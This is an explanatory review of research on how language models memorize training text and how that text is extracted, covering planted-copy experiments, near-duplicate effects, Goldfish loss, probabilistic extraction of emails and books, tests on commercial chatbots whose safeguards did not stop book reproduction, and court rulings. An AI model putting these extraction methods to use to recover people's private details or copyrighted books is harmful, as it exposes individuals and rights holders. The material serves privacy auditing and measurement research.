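The passages that models complete are often common kinds of text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this test with another model, the memorized passages included many software licences and other boilerplate. But extraction also finds text that is not repeated. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) traced passages that Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, copied without any prompt. The first 50 tokens of 40% of these passages occurred at least 100 times in the training data, and those of 18% occurred exactly once, though counting exact matches misses near-copies.

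The distinction matters to someone who wants a text removed. With a low counterfactual score, the model may still be able to recite the text, even after the developer deletes one copy and retrains. A high score means that deletion would make a real difference, but not that anyone can extract the text now.

Rare text also needs exposure before a model can store it. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes, so a model saw even a unique document 60 times. The scores rose with the number of passes. Large language models usually make far fewer passes over most of their data, so their scores for unique documents could be much lower. Morris and colleagues also removed exact duplicates before finding that passages with rare words were memorized most. This kept the number of copies nearly constant, so the remaining differences between passages were in how well the rest of the data predicted them.

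## Experiments that plant repeated text in training data

Retraining a model without a text shows how that text affects it, but training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much. Researchers can get similar evidence from a single training run by planting texts that the training data doesn't already contain. They decide at random how many copies of each text to insert, train the model, and test how well it predicts or reproduces each one. Texts that get zero copies serve as matched controls. Because the counts are random, a text with 64 copies is on average no more famous or inherently easier to predict than a text with none, so any difference in recall comes from the copies.

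The design goes back to 2019, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets, now usually called canaries, in training data and checked whether the finished model ranked them unusually high among similar secrets. In 2022, two groups studied repetition already present in training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues developed ways to delete it, including one that removes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of copies of a passage is strongly related to how often a model regenerates it, as Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) recount in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Natural copies are weaker evidence than planted ones because a passage repeated a thousand times on the web is often a famous quotation or a template, which may also make it easier for a model to reproduce.

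### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained two versions for each combination of model size and amount of text, one on the web text alone and one on the same text with planted material. The material includes passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and questions from standard tests. The researchers inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer different counts for the smaller collections. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts. They then placed each copy between two ordinary documents.

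The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The planted material did not lower the models' scores on general tests. Even if the 8-billion-parameter model stored every copy separately at 3 bits per token, the planted text would take up 240 million bits, less than 1% of the model's capacity of about 29 billion bits. The model had plenty of capacity for these texts, so the experiment tests whether ordinary training uses it to store them.

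### Personal details

One set of planted biographies follows a template that gives nine details about a person, including the name, birthplace, university, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues simulated an attacker who is missing one detail and either picks it from a list of candidates or has the model write it. When the attacker had the rest of the biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the right detail almost every time for people whose biographies occurred just 16 times. The attacker succeeded much less often with only a name.

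The near-perfect result therefore describes an attacker who already knows a lot about the person. The best-informed attack also uses the text after the gap and works only with a list of candidates, so some of this success comes from picking out the right candidate rather than getting the model to reproduce the detail unaided. Results also differed between kinds of detail, so a model can store one fact from a document and miss another.

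In a separate run, the researchers planted many differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, and an attacker could still recover the details. At high copy counts on the larger model, attacks that used only the name worked better than they had with exact copies. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can answer questions about stored facts only if the wording varied in training. Deleting identical text does little to protect someone whose details appear in many different documents.

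The chat logs leaked less. Each came from a user with a made-up personality, which the chats reflected without stating it. The models did hardly better than chance at choosing the right personality for a given username. When given the personality instead, the larger model did best on chats with 64 copies, where it picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time.

The choice of test also affects how much memorization a researcher finds. The larger model's code lengths were significantly shorter for Wikipedia passages planted four times than for unplanted passages, but exact reproduction did not differ until there were 16 copies.

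Membership inference detects these weaker traces. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the table gives the chance that an attack rates a planted text as more likely to have been in the training data than an unplanted text of the same kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and each entry is the best score from four attacks.

| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
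|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions (MMLU) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wei and colleagues found that when the number of copies was equal, a book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how well the smaller model memorized it, and only a slight difference for the larger model. They had expected models to memorize popular books better, because people discuss those books elsewhere on the web.

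The researchers also tried three published methods for removing planted text from a model after training. All three weakened the model's memory of the chosen texts but also damaged its memory of similar texts that the researchers wanted it to keep. Controlling the number of copies before training looks more reliable.

### Test questions

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three of the planted tests: PopQA, where the model writes the answer to a trivia question; HellaSwag, where it chooses the most likely ending for a passage; and PIQA, where it chooses between two ways of doing an everyday task.

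On questions that had not been planted, the models were no better than their twins, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, they did worse than their twins. Wei and colleagues had planted some WinoGrande questions with the blank filled in and others as multiple choice. Models did worse on planted questions in the format they hadn't seen than on new questions. For questions planted as multiple choice, accuracy in the other format fell as the number of copies rose, so the models had learned particular strings and very little about the task.

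One copy can have an effect even if capacity is divided evenly across tokens. The larger model has 0.29 bits for each token of the smaller corpus, or about 14 bits for a 50-token question, and choosing between two answers takes one bit. The mistake in this case is assuming that such a small trace can't affect the answer.

The biographies with 16 copies also fit an even division of capacity if the copies of each biography share one record. That record gets 4.6 bits per token, compared with only 0.29 when each copy is counted separately. Since 4.6 bits is roughly enough to store ordinary text in full, a negligible share of the training data can be almost completely recoverable.

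### Larger corpora and the order of training

Both corpora contain the same planted texts, so each text is one-fifth as frequent in the larger corpus. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall rose more slowly with the number of copies when it had trained on the larger corpus, which has 500 billion tokens, than on the smaller one. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues had earlier found the same for contaminated test questions. The 8-billion-parameter model also memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies.

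These results support the capacity view. If the number of copies stays fixed, a model memorizes less when it trains on more data and more when it has more weights. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive text by training on a larger corpus. But dilution works only if the additional data doesn't contain the text. A bigger crawl of the web will probably bring in more quotations from a popular novel, while a page that exists in one place will still occur once.

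Dilution alone doesn't show that the model ran short of storage, because the copies in a corpus five times larger are also five times further apart, and the model has longer to forget a text before it sees the next copy. Six more models, each with 1 billion weights, help to separate the two explanations. All trained on 100 billion tokens, but the researchers restricted the planted texts to one half or one quarter of the run.

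The finished model showed no sign of having memorized the planted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. When they appeared only in the last quarter, more of them were extractable than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The number of weights and the amount of data were the same each time, so the average capacity argument yields the same bound for all of these models, even though measured memorization varied with the timing.

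Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive text early in training. But the developer would have to know which text is sensitive, and leaving that text out would be safer. Some text also has to come last, and it will be the easiest to extract.

### How steeply recall rises with copies

Experiments with longer passages show how much a model can store after enough repetitions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) planted passages of 8,192 tokens (about 16 pages) from public-domain books. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on about 83 billion tokens, using a separate set of 500 passages for each number of copies, from 1 to 128. They then gave the models only the first 50 tokens of a passage.

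The largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 passages with 128 copies, 131 passages with 64 copies, and 46 with 32. Its longest perfect reproduction was 5,000 tokens with 16 copies and 50 tokens with 8. With fewer than 8 copies, it never reproduced 50 tokens perfectly. The smallest model reproduced 7,000 tokens for one passage with 128 copies. Even 128 copies of a passage make up only about one part in 80,000 of the training data.

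These conditions favored memorization. Each passage filled the whole context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once, so every copy began at the same position. When the prompt started slightly later in the passage, recall dropped sharply. A tester who starts the prompt in the middle of a chapter can therefore miss text that the model would reproduce if the prompt started at the first line.

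Noor and colleagues measured the same kind of curve for private details in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, among 75,000 other examples. They then trained four small models for three passes over the data, so a detail with five copies came up 15 times. The attacker knew the text that preceded each detail in the training data.

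Llama 3.2 revealed 16% of the details with 5 copies, 64% of those with 10, and 95% of those with 20. Gemma 2 revealed more at the same counts, with 47% at 5 copies and 88% at 10. Gemma 3 revealed almost none at up to 10 copies, then 8% at 20 and 62% at 50. VaultGemma revealed 46% at 50 copies, although its developers had pretrained it with differential privacy, because that guarantee covers only the pretraining data and not records added later.

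Different details had different numbers of copies, so Noor and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 details at each level. Extraction rose from zero with 1 copy to 36% with 5 and 90% with 10, so the repetition itself caused the increase. The thresholds may not carry over to other settings, since the planted details made up about a tenth of the training examples and one of the training tasks was to output private information.

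Part of the steepness comes from requiring every token to be right. If a detail is ten tokens long, raising the probability of getting each token right from 50% to 90% raises the chance of extracting the whole detail from 0.1% to 35%. A steady gain in what the model has stored can therefore look like a sudden jump.

When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the models with differential privacy, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. But differential privacy also lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47%.

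### Copies that nobody planted

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can count the copies of a text that occur in it naturally. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count how often sentences of 10 to 16 words from six classic novels occur in the data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. He then tested whether these sentences were easier for a small OLMo 2 model to predict than unseen ones, most of which differed from a real sentence by one word.

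A score of 0.5 on the test is equivalent to guessing. Sentences with 1 to 9 copies scored 0.66, those with 10 to 99 scored 0.59, and those with 100 to 999 scored 0.57. These differences are within the noise, so the number of copies seems to make no difference up to about a thousand. Twelve famous lines, with a median of 1,192 copies, scored 0.83, but such lines are famous everywhere, so the test can't separate the effect of the copies from the effect of fame.

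Nik Khah's second test compared the OLMo 2 and Pythia families on the same 747 sentences, which removes most differences in difficulty. Sentences that were relatively more common in OLMo 2's data were slightly easier for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model than for a Pythia model of similar size. The rank correlation was −0.08, so the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation.

This looks hard to reconcile with Hubble, where 16 copies had a large effect. But his sentences are very short, and changing one word leaves most of a memorized sentence intact, so memorization may lower the code lengths of his controls too. The index also counts only exact matches. Classic novels exist in many editions with different punctuation and line breaks, so a sentence with one exact copy may have dozens of near-copies, which would shrink the measured difference between his groups. His results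 show that a low code length for a short sentence is poor evidence that the model saw it, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a hundred copies have no effect on the model.

### Why removing exact copies is not enough

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They planted 100-token passages along with altered versions, trained four existing models further on them, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect on membership inference. Each altered copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one when 10 of the 100 tokens were replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half were. With a random token inserted between each block of 20 original tokens, a copy was worth 0.83 of an exact one. Replacements that kept the meaning helped only marginally more than random ones,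 so the effect depended mostly on the shared tokens.

Near-copies are also very common. In SlimPajama, whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 that differ in at most 10% of their tokens. If each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, those 3,000 would be equivalent to 1,800 exact copies. Deleting all the exact copies would then remove only about a third of the passage's effective repetition. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured the value of a near-copy using far fewer copies.

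Very few changes can get a repeated passage past a filter that matches exact runs of 50 tokens. Changing one token in each quarter of a 100-token passage leaves no unchanged run longer than 48. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested ten copies with four changes each and reported a membership score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. In the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, almost 30% of repeated passages had at least one near-copy with at most four replaced tokens.

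Exact deduplication is still worthwhile. In a repeat of the test on Gemma 2, going from ten copies to one cut extraction from 90% to zero. But a 50-token filter misses short strings, such as the choir treasurer's phone number, when the surrounding text differs from page to page. It also misses reworded facts, and it has no effect on repetition from training on the same data several times. Hubble showed that even a single remaining copy can help a model with a test question.

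Redundancy within a passage may also affect whether a model memorizes it. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied about 10,000 passages from the Pile and reports that about 79% of the passages memorized by the Pythia models had low redundancy, meaning that their tokens were hard to predict from one another. This would fit the earlier finding that models store passages with rare words best. However, the 79% is hard to interpret, because the abstract ends by calling more redundant text more memorable, and the formula printed in the paper gives higher redundancy scores to less predictable text. The paper shows more clearly that small changes to the prompt greatly reduced recall of memorized passages, so a misquoted prompt can make a stored text seem absent.

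### A training loss that skips tokens

Besides deduplicating the data, developers can change how a model learns from it. *Apertus* (2025) describes two Swiss language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens with a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make every token of a text more likely. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of this adjustment, about 2% in this case. A fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens determines which ones, so the same tokens are left out in every exact copy of a text. The model never learns those tokens from the copies, however many it sees, and a recitation tends to go wrong when it reaches one. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) reports that the method can prevent memorization, based on tests that included many passes over a few texts.

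The Apertus developers planted book passages up to 128 times and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They measured the share of the original 500 tokens that appeared in the continuation in the same order. The larger model scored 0.178 on unplanted passages and 0.188 on passages planted 128 times, so verbatim recall stayed at the level of chance resemblance. Longer prompts, of up to 5,000 tokens, made no difference.

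By contrast, the 8-billion-parameter model in Xu and colleagues' experiment recited 16 pages from half of the passages that were planted 128 times. Goldfish loss probably explains part of the gap, but Apertus also trained on about 180 times as much text, which diluted the copies. The larger Apertus model also had time to forget, because the planting stopped 3 trillion tokens before the end of training. Measuring the effect of Goldfish loss alone at this scale would require training an otherwise identical model on the same data with the ordinary loss.

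The method also leaves 98% of the tokens in place, so a model may still be able to answer questions about a passage it can't recite.

Goldfish loss fails on near-copies for much the same reason that exact deduplication misses them. Of 10,672 planted passages, Apertus reproduced 22 closely, all from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web data already contained these works in other layouts. An extra line break changes which of the following tokens Goldfish loss drops, so the model can learn from one version what is missing from another. The 22 passages barely affect the average score, and the developers found them by examining the highest-scoring passages.

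## Extraction from released models

The Apertus developers knew which passages to check for because they had planted them in the training data. Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders rarely know how many copies of a text a model trained on. Outsiders can still test the model on texts that were probably in that data.

### One attempt or many

The standard test uses 100 tokens of a training text. The first 50, the prefix, serve as the prompt, and the model must reproduce the other 50, the suffix, exactly. Most studies give the model one attempt and use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always produces the same continuation, and the model either passes or fails.

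This test can miss a stored text, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. In one of their examples, a Pythia model with 12 billion weights gets the first 36 tokens of a suffix right, but gives the correct 37th token only the second-highest probability. Greedy decoding therefore picks the wrong token, and the rest of the output differs from the stored text. But chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With that method, the model has a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix each time it is prompted, so extracting it would take about six attempts on average.

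The tester doesn't have to make those attempts. The extraction probability p follows from the model's token probabilities, and the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Hayes and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail is part of Pythia's training data. A model with 2.8 billion weights completed 1.3% of the emails in one greedy attempt, but repeated sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. One greedy attempt can also overstate the risk. With the smaller model, a user had to sample each email about 17 times before 1.3% of them, the greedy rate, had at least an even chance of being extracted. The choice of test also changed which of two similar models looked more likely to leak.

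With unlimited attempts, however, a model will produce some texts by luck. To see how often, Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on emails that the model had not trained on. Given 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The comparison is rough because the unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset and probably read differently from office mail.

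Cooper and colleagues' study of books uses a far stricter threshold, a probability of at least 0.1% on a single attempt. To reach it, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% over 50 consecutive tokens. A model that has only learned English couldn't do this on ordinary prose, because after a phrase like "She opened the" it has to divide its probability among dozens of reasonable nouns. At every such point, a model that reaches the threshold puts nearly all its probability on the word the author chose.

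The length of the suffix matters as much as its probability. A 10-token suffix reaches 0.1% if each token has a probability of only 50%, which is common in stock phrases and addresses. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the minimum that researchers in the field accept.

### What the early averages measured

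In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered verbatim training text from ChatGPT, even though chatbot training makes a model much less likely to continue a document word for word.

Such studies usually report averages, which are easy to misread. Lemley and Cooper write that earlier estimates of the share of training passages that models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. But in the sentence they quote, Nasr and colleagues write that verbatim training data takes up about 10% of "the entire model capacity", which is a different quantity. Exact copies can take up a good part of a model's storage even when its extraction rate is tiny. In the 70-billion-parameter model used for the earlier calculations, a tenth of the capacity would be enough to make about 180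 million passages of 50 tokens extractable, which is only 0.06% of the training set.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues measured individual books instead. They took 200 books from Books3, half at random. The other half included books by authors suing Meta, along with popular and obscure titles. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The Llama and Pythia models had been trained on Books3. The developers of the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models had not said whether they used it, and Microsoft's Phi 4 had not been trained on whole copyrighted books.

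For each book, a program took the first 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 when given the first 50. It then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 of these windows. The windows overlap because recall depends on where a prompt begins, so a test that cut the book into separate blocks could miss passages that the model has stored.

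Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on a random sample of Books3 passages. (It is a coincidence that this equals the upper limit calculated earlier for a model of that size, because that limit applied to the whole training set.) Yet the same model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. More than half of the novel lies in passages with an extraction probability of at least 25%, so extracting any one of them would take at most four attempts on average.

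The next table compares the coverage of two books in three models. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
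| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. In Llama 3.1 70B, 43% of *Harry Potter* lies in passages that the model would complete exactly at least half the time, and about 96% lies in passages it would complete exactly at least 0.1% of the time. For *Sandman Slim*, the share is below 0.4% in every model at the thresholds shown.

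The two Llama models are a problem for the average capacity argument. They are nearly the same size, but Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, average capacity fell from 0.17 bits per training token to 0.017. If that capacity were spread evenly, the newer model should have memorized *Harry Potter* less well, but coverage of the book at the 1% level more than tripled. Nobody outside Meta knows why, but a larger crawl contains more quotations and pirated copies of a popular novel, and Meta may also have trained on some sources more than once.

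Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, although many were above 10%. Fame explains part of the difference, but a book's coverage would be hard to guess from its title alone. *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the sample, reached 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9% and 5.8% in the DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size.

Low coverage can also mean that the prompts were too short. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prefix length, even though the model had memorized most of the book.

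Coverage measures what the weights contain, not whether someone without the book could extract it, because the researchers took the prefixes for every passage from the book itself. So they also tried to generate *Harry Potter* as one continuous text. Starting from a few words of its first sentence, Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 99.2% on a measure of how closely its word sequences matched the original, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling.

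Lemley and Cooper report that the same program also produced hundreds of pages of *1984* but failed on *Sandman Slim*. When given the novel's opening sentences, the model wrote a different story in a similar tone, though it named the hero, James Stark, who wasn't in the prompt. The model had evidently stored some facts about the book, perhaps from reviews, but not enough of its text to reproduce it.

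### Tests on books the models had not seen

If the method counted fluent guessing as memorization, it would report extraction from books that a model had never trained on. In the first of two checks for this error, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Phi 4 with *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It flagged four small areas of the book, all famous quotations that are common on the web, including passages from the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

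They then ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. Among about 62,000 other windows, the most probable suffix had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. With a gap this large, lucky guesses will rarely pass the threshold, but many passages that the model has stored less firmly will also fall below it.

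### Books in commercial systems

People mostly use models through commercial services, whose developers train the models to refuse some requests and may also filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in late summer 2025. They notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

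Most of the tests recovered 10% of a book or less, but one system reproduced a few books nearly in full, including two still under copyright. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the results ranged from part of the first chapter to almost the entire text, depending on the system. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the results don't show how much of a typical book could be extracted. They also used different settings for each system and warn against using the results to rank the systems.

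The study shows that safeguards do not remove a memorized book from a model. A filter can block text that the model would otherwise produce, so a refusal is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can argue that a verbatim match alone doesn't prove that a model stored anything, because a model may be able to produce a passage without having trained on that exact passage. They can cite two of the experiments described earlier. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on deduplicated web text completed their training passages no more often than unseen ones. In the work by Liu and colleagues, models could still complete up to 40% of the passages studied after every exact copy was deleted from the training data.

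A prompt can also make a model output text that it has not memorized. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the OLMo 2 model 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones, and told it to repeat each of them. It repeated 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones. This is clearly not extraction, but subtler tests can have the same flaw. One published method counts a sentence as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. The method succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it also succeeded on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

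A recent dispute shows how much a lenient measure can matter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training. It counted a word of the book as reproduced if any five-word run containing it also appeared in the model's output. Cooper points out that the output for each book was about 100 times as long as the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count wherever it occurred in the book, even if the model had written it about another scene. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages the model was supposed to recall.

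Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, are real extraction. But the paper has no tests on unseen books, so he can't tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. His objection is convincing and supports part of the sceptics' case, because a high figure for "extracted" text may mostly reflect how predictable English is.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which Lemley and Cooper summarize as the claim that extraction depends too heavily on prompts and prior knowledge to show that the model itself contains the work. The paper compares extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan. The scan contains some information about what a person saw, but another system has to interpret it to produce the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second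 system, because the tested model generates the text itself. They are right as long as the prompt doesn't supply the text, which has to be checked for each extraction method.

### Comparing like with like

To answer the sceptics, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues base every claim on a comparison between passages from the training data and unseen passages with the same source, format and length. Anything that makes a passage easy to produce without memorization, such as stock phrasing or a prompt that leaks the answer, raises the scores of the unseen passages too.

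Researchers then use the control scores to set the threshold above which a passage counts as memorized. Suppose there are 5,000 controls and the researchers accept false alarms on 0.1% of unseen passages. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score. If the passage were an unseen text of the same kind as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of its landing in the top five would be at most 5 in 5,001. This calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it is valid only if the controls are comparable to the passage and unseen by the model.

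A test on OLMo 2 used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the training data ends and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated 2024. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 7.54% of the training passages in one greedy attempt. The false-alarm rate on the controls was 1.84%, so predictability alone would account for about 24% of the apparent extractions, though the test can't identify which ones. With suffixes of 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-alarm rate was 0.04%. That rate came from a single control that turned out to have been in the training data.

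Short suffixes therefore gave ten times as many matches but weaker evidence. Probabilities show this more clearly than single attempts. A 10-token suffix needed a probability of about 95% to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token suffix needed only about nine in a million. After limiting false alarms to about 0.1% and subtracting them, the researchers found memorization in 2.64% of passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes.

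Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that both sceptical studies overlooked near-copies among the texts they treated as unseen. This answers Liu and colleagues well, since they themselves found near-duplicates of every surviving passage they traced. It is less convincing against Morris and colleagues, who had already compared their results with a control set. Their result and the new one can both be correct, because Morris and colleagues trained small models on deduplicated text, whereas OLMo 2 is much larger and was trained on data with many near-copies.

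Cooper co-wrote the book study, the commercial-systems study, the work on extraction probability and this reply to the sceptics, so these papers are not independent checks on one another. Readers can still judge the matched-control method on its own, and anyone can repeat the OLMo 2 experiment because the data and code are public.

### Memorized passages that nobody could extract

The same group applied the method to whole books. They paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They scored every window in both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer one, after removing quotations from older works. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which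 Llama had certainly seen.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. By this standard, the model had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed. Raising each threshold by a factor of 100,000 lowered the first three figures to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%, so most of the memorized text had passed the original thresholds by a wide margin.

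This is weaker evidence than the Wikipedia experiment, because a single control book can't establish a false-alarm rate. The match is also imperfect, since a sequel's new characters and events may make it harder to predict than an old book for reasons other than memorization. The thresholds apply only to these books and to 50-token prefixes. With longer prefixes, the most probable suffix in Emily Henry's unseen novel had a probability of about 10^-16, well above the highest of the four thresholds.

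The 68.5% figure also overstates the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could recover. A probability of 10^-21 corresponds to a code length of about 70 bits, and 10^-27 to about 90. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier, an unmemorized 50-token passage takes 150 bits. A passage just above the threshold is therefore easier to encode than ordinary unseen prose, but recovering its exact words would still take 70 to 90 bits of information that the model doesn't provide, so the model holds a partial record of the passage rather than a copy.

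If a model has a probability of 10^-21 of producing a passage on each attempt, it needs about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if its score exceeds those of matched controls and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

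The second condition is needed because a language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. If a single success after unlimited attempts counted as extraction, almost every sentence would be extractable, and the definition would not measure the risk to an author. Fixing the number of attempts and requiring near-certainty makes the definition testable. With 100,000 attempts per passage and a required 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7% is extractable if up to five tokens may differ. More than half of the book is thus in passages that show signs of memorization but that no one could realistically get the model to reproduce.

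How many attempts to allow is a matter of judgement. The researchers chose 100,000 as an illustration. Users of a popular chatbot could easily exceed that together, although few would happen to type the 50 tokens that come just before a memorized passage. A program that searches for the most probable continuation can also find some passages in far fewer attempts than random sampling.

### How courts have treated particular works

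Copyright protects individual works, so an average extraction rate should carry little weight in court. The main rulings of 2025 depended on evidence about the works in dispute. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. In November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich held that both memorizing the lyrics in the model and outputting them were acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

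The judgment, which OpenAI has appealed, says that the lyrics "are reproducibly fixed in the models", in a translation that the law firm Taylor Wessing published in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court left open how memorization works in detail. According to a summary by another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the court also considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values. The average capacity argument doesn't help under this reasoning, because once simple prompts had produced these lyrics, it didn't matter how little the model had stored of everything else.

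In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion in the Getty case. *A landmark decision in Munich*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes a sharp contrast between the two rulings and calls the technical arguments about weights decisive in London. Some of the contrast comes from the evidence. GEMA could point to outputs that matched its lyrics, while Getty did not allege that the model had memorized any of its pictures. A claimant whose picture Stable Diffusion reproduces could still test whether English law differs from German law on this point.

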